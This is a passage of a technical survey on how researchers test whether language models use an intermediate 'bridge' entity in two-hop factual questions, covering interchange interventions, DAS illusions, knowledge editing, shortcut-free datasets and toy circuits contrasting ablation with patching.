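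A researcher can misidentify the bridge entity in the same way. If a subspace holds the city, swapping it will change "Austin" to "Sacramento" as reliably as if it held the state, because later layers can work out the state and its capital from Oakland. Perfect IIA for the state therefore does not show that the model has completed the first hop at that site. To test whether it has, a researcher can look for the city inside the subspace, or check that the same swap does not change the answer to a question about the city's river.

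### Comparing the two-hop algorithm with its rivals

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what to make of an alignment that succeeds on 70% of interchanges. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be completely misleading. They studied GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly. One hypothesis resembles a two-hop computation, with the first sum in the role of the bridge:

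P = X + Y, then O = P + Z

Another resembles a model that has already found its answer:

P = X + Y + Z, then O = P

The second hypothesis had perfect IIA at every layer, including early layers where X, Y and Z were still stored separately. This is an extreme case of answer leakage, since the swapped subspace carries all the information needed to produce the output. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it fits without specifying any intermediate steps. The hypothesis that the network adds X and Y first was only partly accurate between layers 5 and 11, as were the hypotheses for the other orders of addition.

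They suggest that the network may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs, and so they divide the inputs among several algorithms. For two-hop questions, a combined model of this kind would be:

B = F_B(S) for questions in the bridge group, and ∅ (no value) otherwise

A = F_A(B, r₂) for questions in the bridge group, and G(S, r₂) otherwise

Here G is a memorised link from the subject to the answer. Dallas might go in one group and a small Texan town in the other.

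Pîslar and colleagues assign inputs to algorithms by testing every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 for an algorithm if both interchanges succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, they build a group by adding inputs in order of total score, highest first, as long as the average score within the group stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat. The strength of the final hypothesis is the share of inputs that they do not assign to the trivial model.

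A second task was evaluating short logical expressions. When the required faithfulness was 100%, each algorithm alone covered at most half of the 64 inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, every algorithm covered every input, alone or in combination, so an IIA of 80% on this task is not evidence for one algorithm over another.

This method has limits for detecting shortcuts because the trivial model fits everything. When a question is left to the trivial model, the language model may have answered it from a memorised link or through a bridge at some other site. It is more informative to treat the shortcut as a separate hypothesis, which predicts that replacing the bridge leaves the old answer in place, and to count the cases that match.

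The pattern of failures also matters. If 30 of 100 interchanges leave the old answer in place and nearly all of those 30 have a large city as the base, the model probably relies on the bridge for some questions and on a direct link for others. If the failures also depend on the source, both routes may contribute to the same answer, and which one prevails may vary. A combined model can't describe this second case because it assigns each question to a single algorithm. The hypothesised algorithm would need to include both routes and a rule for adding their contributions. Because the method selects the inputs on which an algorithm does well, the resulting groups should also be tested on new questions.

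### Objection: a flexible enough map fits anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated an alignment map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any neural network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under certain assumptions. These include input-injectivity (different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers) and output-surjectivity (every possible output has a hidden activation that can produce it).

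The two-hop case gives a rough idea of why this is possible. If Dallas and Oakland leave different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can do the first hop itself by assigning each city the right state, even if the network never computed the state. After the swap, the reverse map only has to supply an activation that makes the later layers produce "Sacramento".

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They repeated the equality experiment with non-linear maps and reached over 80% IIA on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. On the sentences about Mary and John, they reached 100% with randomly initialised language models. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

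Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem, as Sutter and colleagues accept. A rotation, for example, can't contain a lookup table of cities and states. But there is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss a bridge stored that way. Unrestricted maps could find it, but they will also find representations that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

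When testing whether a model uses a bridge, allowing an unrestricted map is a more serious risk than requiring a simple one, because success with an unrestricted map is no evidence about the network. Success with a simple map is evidence, and the restriction mainly weakens negative results. If a rotation fails, the bridge may still have a more complicated form.

Even a search limited to rotations needs a control. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks for the equality task, which has 16 numbers per input. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search could then find a match among many random mechanisms. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows how much of a score comes from the search. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became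 simpler as language models were trained, so the simplest map that works is also worth reporting.

### Objection: a swap can wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raise a problem that affects even a single direction. Suppose that a site contains two perpendicular directions of length 1:

- v_disc is disconnected. It differs between the Dallas and Oakland runs, but no later layer reads it.
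- v_dorm is dormant. Later layers would respond to a change along it by answering "Sacramento", but it has the same value in both runs.

Neither direction carries the state to the answer. But a search may find the direction halfway between them:

v = (v_disc + v_dorm)/√2

Let δ be the difference between the two runs along v_disc. Swapping the Oakland value along v into the Dallas run gives

h_new = h_Dallas + (δ/2)(v_disc + v_dorm)

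The change along v_disc has no effect on the later layers, but the change of δ/2 along v_dorm makes the model answer "Sacramento", so v looks like the bridge. If we had copied the whole vector from the Oakland run, the component along v_dorm would have kept its ordinary value and the model would still have answered "Austin".

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLP layers. Later layers receive an MLP's hidden activations only after multiplication by an output matrix, which maps many directions to zero, so many directions are disconnected. On the Mary and John task, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem and confirmed one direction there with further experiments on the mechanism.

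They also give an equivalent description, in which the site has two working pathways that normally cancel. If δ = 1 and the score of "Sacramento" rises by 1 for each unit along v_dorm, swapping v raises the score by ½, swapping the perpendicular direction (v_disc − v_dorm)/√2 lowers it by ½, and swapping both changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of real pathways that cancel exactly.

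Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful and that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" (as reported in *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The two sides are partly asking different questions. A dormant pathway is a real property of the network, and it matters for knowing what an intervention could make the model do. But it does not help explain an answer the model gave while the pathway was inactive.

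### Comparing a learned swap with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a way to measure the problem without first settling the dispute. They compare each learned swap with a whole-state patch, which copies the entire vector at the same site. The patch isn't trained, so its effect can't come from a search.

For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If Δ is the difference between the source and base vectors, and w measures how sensitive the answer's score is to each direction, then swapping a direction d has an effect of about (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ), and patching the whole state has an effect of about wᵀΔ. So swapping one part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector only if the rest of the vector has an opposing effect. Standard DAS tends to select such parts because its training objective keeps rewarding larger effects.

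In the published results of Makelov and colleagues, patching the suspicious MLP direction reduced the score difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%. The direction's effect therefore did not come from the layer's ordinary contents. But patching the residual-stream direction that they had confirmed also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, reducing the difference by 140.7% compared with 123.6%. A larger effect than the whole-state patch is therefore a reason for caution, not proof that a direction is illusory.

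Tanyel and Ayvaz then tested 90 tasks on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last vector before the output, where a whole-state patch has the same effect as replacing the whole question. A single direction trained with the usual DAS objective typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the true effect, it came within about 3%, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

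In six smaller models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the scores even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole question. Much of the direction's extra effect passed through attention, because a learned direction can increase attention to a site that would otherwise receive little.

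IIA is affected as well. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites, the learned direction produced the source's answer significantly more often than the whole-state patch did. Testing on held-out pairs does not solve this, because it removes effects specific to the training examples but not a push towards the answer that every example shares.

A study of bridges should therefore report a whole-state patch beside every learned swap. The comparison is weaker when the model holds several copies of the bridge. If three positions hold Texas and any one is enough, patching the whole state at one or two of them will have no effect. A large effect from a whole-state patch is also ambiguous, because the vector may carry the city or the finished answer along with the bridge.

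### What a high score says about necessity

If an alignment passes these checks and scores 100% on pairs with different answers, replacing Texas with California removes "Austin" every time. The probability of necessity on those pairs is therefore 1, with California as the stated replacement.

A model can align perfectly with the two-hop algorithm and still answer correctly when Texas is removed rather than replaced. In the earlier example, the bridge route adds 3 to the score of its answer and a memorised link adds 2 to "Austin", so the new bridge determines the top answer in every interchange. The alignment is perfect because the output map keeps only the top answer and discards the scores. But if an ablation removes the bridge's contribution, "Austin" still has a score of 2 and "Sacramento" has 0, so the model still answers "Austin".

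The two results don't contradict each other, because causal abstraction requires agreement only for interventions that have a counterpart in the algorithm. In the two-hop algorithm, B is always some state, and an ablated vector doesn't correspond to any of them. To make the alignment cover ablation, a researcher has to add an empty value for B and specify the algorithm's answer for it. A pure two-hop algorithm could not derive "Austin" from an empty B, but an algorithm with a backup link would still produce it, so ablation can distinguish these two hypotheses when ordinary interchanges can't.

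If the high score comes from a learned direction that fails the comparison with the whole state, even the limited claim about California is in doubt. In the dormant pathway example, swapping v removes "Austin" even though no later layer reads the only direction that distinguishes the two states. The probability of necessity computed from that swap would be high for a bridge the model does not use.

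A variable can be necessary even when the score is below 100%. In the AND network that scored 81.25%, replacing either unit's "true" value with a "false" one always stopped the network from answering "true", so both units were necessary for that answer. All six failures were interchanges in which the network should have answered "true" but did not.

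## Counterfactual consistency: does the answer agree with the changed fact?

There is no single standard metric called counterfactual consistency. Researchers have used several tests that compare a model's two-hop answer with the answer implied by its own second-hop knowledge. The tests differ in what the researcher changes first. Let b be the bridge and K(b) the model's answer when asked only the second-hop question, such as "What is the capital of Texas?"

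- *Agreement* is the share of two-hop questions to which the model answers K(b) without any intervention.
- *Change* is the share of cases in which a researcher alters the first-hop fact, so that it leads to b′ instead of b, and the model then answers K(b′).
- *Invariance* is the share of cases in which a researcher changes where the bridge comes from but not the bridge itself, for instance by replacing Dallas with Houston, and the model still answers K(b).

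K(b) is what the model has learned, which may be false. If a model has learned that Los Angeles is the capital of California, the consistent answer after a change from Texas to California is "Los Angeles". "Sacramento" would be correct, but it would suggest that the answer came from somewhere other than what the model has learned about California.

### Why a shortcut can produce agreement

An early measure of agreement compares whole probability distributions instead of single answers. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, paired prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, then

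consistency score = ½ Σᵢ p₁(i) log p₂(i) + ½ Σᵢ p₂(i) log p₁(i)

where the sums run over every token in the vocabulary. The score is never above zero, and it approaches zero when both prompts put nearly all the probability on the same token. It needs no list of correct answers, so it also works when the model's second-hop knowledge is wrong.

The score depends on confidence as well as agreement. Suppose both prompts give two names a probability of 50% each. The distributions are identical, but the score is −0.69. If one prompt gives a name 99% and the other gives it 90%, with the rest on a second name, the distributions differ, but the score is higher, at −0.30. Comparing scores for the same question under two conditions is therefore safer than comparing scores for different questions.

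A larger problem is that a model can score well by using a shortcut. If it has memorised links from both "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" to "Lula", the name of Stevie Wonder's mother, both prompts will produce "Lula". The score will then be close to its maximum even if the model never identifies who sang the song.

Yang and colleagues therefore combined the score with an intervention. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the bridge's name appeared at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They calculated whether nudging the vector there in the direction that most strengthened the name would raise the consistency score. They tested 45,595 pairs of prompts on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At the best layer, the nudge raised the score for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts respectively, compared with 50% by chance.

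The average rate was modest, but it was much higher for some kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its anthem, the rate was above 80% at all three model sizes. This rate counts how often a tiny adjustment moves the output in the expected direction, so it doesn't measure how much of the answer depends on the bridge. Yang and colleagues also note that the model may use other pathways, which would make their results a lower bound.

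### Questions chosen to exclude shortcuts

Another approach keeps the simple comparison of answers but removes the questions that a shortcut could answer. Several of the same researchers did this in a second study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). They give the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

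Their dataset, SOCRATES, excludes both possibilities as far as they could manage:

1. They removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.
2. They removed questions whose bridge is obvious from the subject's name, such as the country of the University of Washington.
3. They asked each model a version without the subject ("In the year the person was born, …") and a version without the first hop. If the model still gave the right answer to either, they excluded the question for that model.
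4. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge first or listed several candidates.

This left 7,232 questions before the model-specific exclusions. The result they report is *latent composability*, the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly when it also answers both single hops correctly. They tested 41 models, and the two best had these scores:

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
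|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because more than 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country, so the high scores in that column come from a small sample. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall. Both models now have successors, but the difference between countries and years is a good reason not to report one average for all two-hop questions.

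Average composability was about three times as high on a dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters. In an older benchmark about celebrities, the subject and answer of 85% of the questions appeared together at least once in a single public training corpus.

The success on countries is good evidence that models can combine facts without a memorised link between subject and answer, but weaker evidence that they use the bridge to do so. For example, a model might infer a national anthem from the language of a university's name without representing the country. Yang and colleagues could not check the training data of most models, but they could for OLMo 7B, whose complete training text is public. OLMo answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point during training. For 12 of those 13, it learned the two single facts before the two-hop answer.

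The filters also make the results less informative about ordinary questions. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so SOCRATES would exclude the Dallas question. A model could use the bridge on every question that passes the filters and still rely on a shortcut for the Dallas question.

### Questions about invented facts

Inventing the facts avoids the need to search a model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an experiment with 693 fictional chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts of every chain, each phrased in 30 ways. They also trained each model on the two-hop questions for 450 chains, to teach it the task, and tested it on the other 243.

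The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where this could be measured, the right answer was no more probable than a random answer from another question. Training the first fact into the lower layers and the second into the upper layers did not help. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge did not help either.

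Llama 3 8B did better when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. This success is hard to interpret because, as the study acknowledges, such a document can teach the model a direct link from Russ to Showing. So although invented facts rule out shortcuts from earlier training, the experiment's own training text can create new ones.

The most informative version mixed invented and real facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented first hops and about 65% of the real second hops, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. The researchers call this definitive evidence of two-hop reasoning, because no document could have linked the fictional person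 to the creator of Scala.

Some of the 20% may reflect guessing rather than reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran this test on 18 sets and also measured accuracy before any training on the invented facts. Accuracy rose from 8% to 17% for Llama 3 8B and from 9% to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Llama could therefore get about half of its final score without knowing the first-hop fact. Its improvement still supports the claim that it can combine the two facts, but only on a small share of questions.

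### Changing a fact in the weights

A researcher can change a fact about a real person instead of inventing a person. Knowledge editing does this by altering a model's weights so that it states a new fact, usually a false one. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of editing a model to state that Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player, is a citizen of the United Kingdom. When asked for the capital of his country, the edited model should answer "London" if it uses the bridge, but its answer should not change if it relies on a memorised link from Mathews to Washington.

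MQuAKE supplies edited facts for its multi-hop questions, and most edited models failed these questions. After edits with ROME, a method that rewrites part of one early MLP layer, Llama 3 8B answered 87% of the single hops correctly but only 18% of the multi-hop questions. With MEMIT, which spreads the change over several early layers, it answered 76% of the single hops and 12% of the multi-hop questions. Yao and colleagues developed CaKE, which trains the model on exercises that require the new fact, such as finding the page of a book on which a person's country appears. With CaKE, the model answered 57% of the multi-hop questions.

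These scores mix two kinds of question. If the edit changes the last hop, the correct answer is the new word that editing trained the model to produce. Only an edit to an earlier hop, followed by an unedited one, tests whether the answer follows a changed bridge. Shi isolated 213 questions of this second kind and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on them. The models could state the new facts 97% to 100% of the time, but after ordinary fine-tuning each answered only 30% of the two-hop questions consistently with those facts. With CaKE, they answered 27% to 34% consistently, so its advantage disappeared. Without any edit, the models answered 51% to 54% of the original questions correctly.

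One edit changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal. When Shi asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 answered "Rome" instead of "Lisbon". A shortcut from gelato to Rome would explain this, but so would an edit that taught the model to say "Portugal" without changing the intermediate representation it uses to find the capital.

To distinguish the two, Shi recorded the original model's state for the new entity in a neutral sentence ("This is about Portugal") and wrote it over the bridge's state in the edited model while that model processed the two-hop question. On Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54–55%. This is not the share of failures repaired, because the edited model already answered some of the 213 questions correctly. Accuracy reached 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3.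 Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

The second hop therefore still worked in many of the cases where the edit seemed to have failed. Distances between vectors also suggest that fine-tuning often failed to install the new fact. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, the bridge's state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit, and in only 38% after fine-tuning. A low change score can mean that the new fact was poorly written into the model, so it is weak evidence that the model answers without a bridge.

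When Shi inserted the new entity's state into unedited Qwen2.5, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity 68% of the time. With no intervention, it answered 51% of the original questions correctly from its own facts. This suggests that an inserted state can work better than the one the model normally produces. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the bridge is sufficient to redirect the answer at that site, but weaker evidence that the model's own bridge usually determines its answer.

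Yao and colleagues ran a related check on unedited models. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". Swaps of this kind changed the answer to match in 85% of cases on Llama 3 8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B. The unedited models could therefore follow a changed intermediate entity, even though their edited versions mostly did not. However, the last token is also where it is hardest to rule out that the swapped-in representation already contained the answer.

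The outcome of an edit also depends on which layers the editing method changes. With ROME, Llama 3 answered 17% of questions correctly when the edit changed the first hop and 8% when it changed the second. With WISE, which changes later layers, it answered 50% and 67% correctly. Yao and colleagues explain that an early-layer edit to the second hop fails to trigger if the bridge appears only after the edited layers, while a late-layer edit to the first hop takes effect only after the model has completed that hop. A researcher who used only one method could attribute the method's failure to the model.

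Edits can also damage other knowledge. Of the questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly before fine-tuning, it still got 83% of the unrelated ones right afterwards, but only 42% of those about the same relation for other subjects. The researcher should therefore ask the edited model the second-hop question again and use that answer as K(b′).

A correct answer after an edit doesn't establish that the original model used the bridge. The training text may have included the answer, which is how Shi explains CaKE's higher scores on the full benchmark. The edit also changes the model under study. Shi developed a training method that pulls the bridge's state towards the original model's state for the new entity, and accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62% and 71%. In models trained this way, putting the old entity back reduced accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. Those models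 depend on the bridge at that site, but the training was designed to put a usable bridge there. The original model could have answered the same questions through a shortcut.

### Changing a fact in the context

A researcher can change a fact in the prompt instead of editing the model's weights. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this for written reasoning, where the model writes out the bridge. Their prompts listed facts about made-up words in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, write down the result of each step and then give the answer.

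For each step, they prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step had a different result. The original prompt already contained the facts needed to continue from that new result, which gave every intervention a predicted answer. They recorded the activations where the model wrote the changed step, pasted them over the matching step in the original run, and let the model continue. On Qwen3-4B, with changes at layer 8, the results were:

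| Intervention | Model gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Paste the changed step over the original step | 76.9% |
| Paste the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Change the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Rewrite the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Paste after the model has answered | 0% |

A shuffled-target control pasted in results from unrelated problems, which did not appear in the prompt, to check whether the model just repeats whatever word it receives. The inserted word became the final answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, depending on the layer. Together with the random-position control, this makes it likely that the model used the changed step to continue the chain.

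Rewriting the text changed the answer more often than pasting activations did, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that rewriting overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. The difference could also mean that pasting changes too little. Pasting activations at layer 8 leaves the original word in place in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens, whereas rewriting the text removes it from every layer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that the two interventions differ in the information available to the model.

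The 76.9% isn't a good estimate for silent bridges, because a model can read a written result again from the first layer onwards, which it can't do with a silent bridge. Even written steps mattered less in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

### Keeping the bridge and changing its source

If later layers look up the answer from the bridge, it should not matter how the model arrived at the bridge. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. In a two-hop question from the training set, they replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation, where the bridge was readable. The new state came from a single fact with a different subject and relation but the same bridge as its result. They then checked whether the model still gave the original answer.

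Early in training, the answer usually did not agree with the changed fact. The network already answered its training questions correctly, but its state for an entity differed too much from one context to another. Later, the answer began to agree when the replacement came from a fact that had also appeared inside two-hop training questions. Accuracy on new combinations of those facts rose at about the same time. Replacements from facts that had appeared only on their own began to work later still, as accuracy rose on new questions that used such facts as the first hop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network generalises because it comes to represent the same entity in the same way across contexts. The matching timing supports this, although it is a correlation within one small network.

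Invariance alone would be weak evidence that a model uses a representation. If a model answers "Austin" without using its representation of Texas, it will still answer "Austin" every time that representation is replaced with the one from the Houston question, so it scores 100%. It would also still answer "Austin" if the replacement were a representation of California or random numbers, and only those tests would show that the model isn't using the representation.

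As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 state with random noise. Accuracy fell, so the network's answers depended on that position. To test whether the answer might already be present at the second relation, they also replaced the state there with one from a question with a different answer. If the network still produced the original answer, it had to be using the bridge they had inserted.

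Low invariance is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues interpret the early failures as rote memorisation, in which the network encodes an entity separately for each context. But a network could also depend on the bridge and store it in a form that works only in the original context. Replacing that state with one from another context would then fail even though the original state was necessary. Low invariance can therefore be evidence against a single shared representation of the bridge without showing that the model doesn't use the bridge.

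Researchers can test invariance without access to activations by asking the same second-hop question about a bridge described in different ways. Yao and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, using questions for which the model could answer both single hops. In their sample, it answered 1,005 two-hop questions correctly. It got another 1,032 wrong, although it correctly answered the same second hop about the same bridge when the question started from a different subject. It got a further 1,240 wrong whichever subject led to the bridge.

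They then checked how often they could decode the bridge and the final answer at the last token:

| Two-hop questions | Bridge decoded | Final answer decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 68% | 57% |
| Failed, but answered from another subject | 60% | 23% |
| Failed from every subject | 18% | 18% |

In the second group, the bridge was readable almost as often as in the correctly answered questions, but the model went on to find the answer much less often. Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge was present but too weak to trigger the second lookup. Copying a later layer's state back into an earlier layer, which gives the remaining layers another chance to use it, corrected many of these failures, which supports this explanation. If they are right, a model can give different answers for two descriptions of the same bridge even if it used no shortcut for either.

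## Seven small circuits on which the criteria disagree

Ablating a representation and swapping it have often led to different conclusions. Some of these conflicts come from blunt interventions or small samples, but others would remain even with exact measurements, because the two interventions measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealised network, and a few invented circuits illustrate it for a two-hop question.

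### Contrast and level

Khemais considers a choice between two answers that depends on whether a score s is above or below zero. On a question x, the score is

s(x) = c(x) + Σᵢ βᵢαᵢ(x)

Here αᵢ(x) is the level of component i, meaning how active it is on that question. The number βᵢ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the score, and c(x) is the contribution of everything else. Suppose the base x_B has a negative score and the source x_A a positive one. Intervening on component i in the base run changes the score by:

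Patching: βᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ = αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)

Ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(x_B)

The effect of patching depends on how much the component's activation differs between the base and source questions, while the effect of ablation depends only on its activation on the base question. Neither effect constrains the size of the other, because the activation on the source question could be anything. Khemais ablates by deleting directions from a component's weights, but also proves that overwriting a single component's activation gives the same result, so the theorem also covers zero ablation.

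Khemais then constructs a network in which patching any one component changes the answer but ablating any one does not. In a version with three components, every β is 1, c is 0.5, and every level is −0.5 in the base and 1 in the source. The base score is then −1 and the source score is 3.5.

- Patching one component raises the base score by 1.5, to 0.5, so the answer changes.
- Ablating one component raises it by 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.
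- Ablating all three raises it by 1.5, to 0.5, so the answer changes.

Khemais attributes the result to redundancy, since the other components and the rest of the network still support the answer when one component is gone. But the network need not have a second copy of anything. A constant preference for the base's answer is enough to preserve that answer after ablation. With the same levels and c = −0.5, patching a single component takes the score from −1 to 0.5, while ablating it takes the score only to −0.5.

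The opposite result is just as easy to construct. If a component has a level of −2 in both questions and the base score is −1, patching changes nothing, but ablation raises the score to 1 and changes the answer.

Khemais found a milder version of the first pattern in a small trained transformer. The network read three key-value pairs, then a marker and a symbol, and had to give the value for the key that the symbol identified. The marker indicated whether the symbol was the key itself or a code that the network had to decode first. Patching the output of the first MLP between the two formats switched the network to the other reading in 85% of cases. When Khemais ablated the same site, the network still answered 57% of the coded questions correctly. In nearly all the other cases it treated the code as the key, so the ablation had removed the decoding step and left the lookup intact.

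### Rules for the circuits

The seven circuits are illustrations, not findings about real models. All of them answer the Dallas question correctly, and the site under test holds the state but not the city. They follow three rules:

- A bridge route worth 3 adds 3 to the logit of the capital of whichever state it reads at the site.
- A shortcut worth 3 adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" when the question names Dallas.
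- A default guess, "Chicago", always has a logit of 1, and the answer with the highest logit wins.

The ablation empties the site. The natural swap writes California there at ordinary strength. The oversized swap writes it at double strength, which doubles the contribution of an ordinary bridge route. The first-hop edit changes the model's stored fact so that Dallas maps to California, but leaves the shortcut from Dallas to Austin unchanged.

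A circuit fits the two-hop causal model if it gives the predicted answer after every natural swap. "Swaps only" marks a circuit that passes this test but still answers "Austin" when the site is empty, where a pure two-hop algorithm could do no better than chance. Unedited agreement means that, without any edits, the circuit's answer matches the model's answer to the question of what the capital of Texas is.

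Each cell gives the winning answer, followed by the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" in that order.

| Circuit | Ablation | Natural swap | Oversized swap | First-hop edit | Fits two-hop model | Unedited agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bridge 3 only | Chicago (0, 0) | Sacramento (0, 3) | Sacramento (0, 6) | Sacramento (0, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Shortcut 3, bridge unread | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | No | Yes |
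| 3. Bridge 2, shortcut 3 | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 2) | Sacramento (3, 4) | Austin (3, 2) | No | Yes |
| 4. Bridge 3, shortcut 2 | Austin (2, 0) | Sacramento (2, 3) | Sacramento (2, 6) | Sacramento (2, 3) | Swaps only | Yes |
| 5. Two bridge copies, testing the one worth 3 | Austin (2, 0) | Sacramento (2, 3) | Sacramento (2, 6) | Sacramento (0, 5) | Swaps only | Yes |
| 5. Testing the copy worth 2 | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 2) | Sacramento (3, 4) | Sacramento (0, 5) | No | Yes |
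| 5. Testing both copies | Chicago (0, 0) | Sacramento (0, 5) | Sacramento (0, 10) | Sacramento (0, 5) | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Shortcut 3, open only if some state is present | Chicago (0, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | No | Yes |
| 7. Shortcut 3, bridge 4 that opens only at unnatural strength | Austin (3, 0) | Austin (3, 0) | Sacramento (3, 4) | Austin (3, 0) | No | Yes |

All seven circuits pass the unedited agreement criterion, even circuit 2, which never reads the bridge. On each of circuits 1 and 2, the other criteria all give the same result, so either circuit would be easy to identify.

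### A bridge route and a shortcut together

Circuits 3 and 4 each contain two working routes, either of which alone would beat the default guess. As in the earlier examples with a memorised link, a natural swap succeeds only if the bridge route is the stronger one, as it is in circuit 4 but not in circuit 3.

After ablation, the answer depends on whether the shortcut is worth more than the default guess, which is worth 1. Both shortcuts are, so the answer is still "Austin" in both circuits. In general, if the bridge route is worth w and the shortcut is worth u, a natural swap redirects the answer when w is greater than both u and 1, and ablation loses the answer when u is less than 1. So when u is between 1 and w, the swap redirects the answer but ablation leaves it unchanged, as in circuit 4.

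In circuit 4, ablation changes the gap between the two capitals by 3, which is the bridge's level in the terms of Khemais's theorem. The swap changes the gap by 6, the contrast, because it removes support for the old answer and adds the same amount to the other capital.

The logits can be misleading too. Ablation lowers the logit of "Austin" by 3 in circuits 1, 4 and 6, although circuit 4 still gives the same answer and circuit 6 never uses the state's identity. A researcher who ranked sites by the drop in that logit would give all three the same score.

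In circuit 3, the oversized swap succeeds and the natural one fails. The oversized swap correctly shows that a later layer reads the bridge, but the natural swap already showed this by raising "Sacramento" from 0 to 2. The oversized swap adds only that a bridge route of twice the normal strength would outweigh the shortcut.

The first-hop edit gives the same logits as the natural swap in every circuit except circuit 5. An edit that doesn't affect the shortcut is in effect a natural swap made one step earlier, so the two tests are not independent evidence when they agree.

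### A second copy that looks like a shortcut

Circuit 5 has no shortcut, so its answer always comes through the bridge. Yet the ablation and both swaps give the same logits as in circuit 4 when we test only the copy worth 3, and the same logits as in circuit 3 when we test only the copy worth 2. No intervention on just one copy can therefore show whether the remaining support for "Austin" comes from a shortcut or from another copy of Texas.

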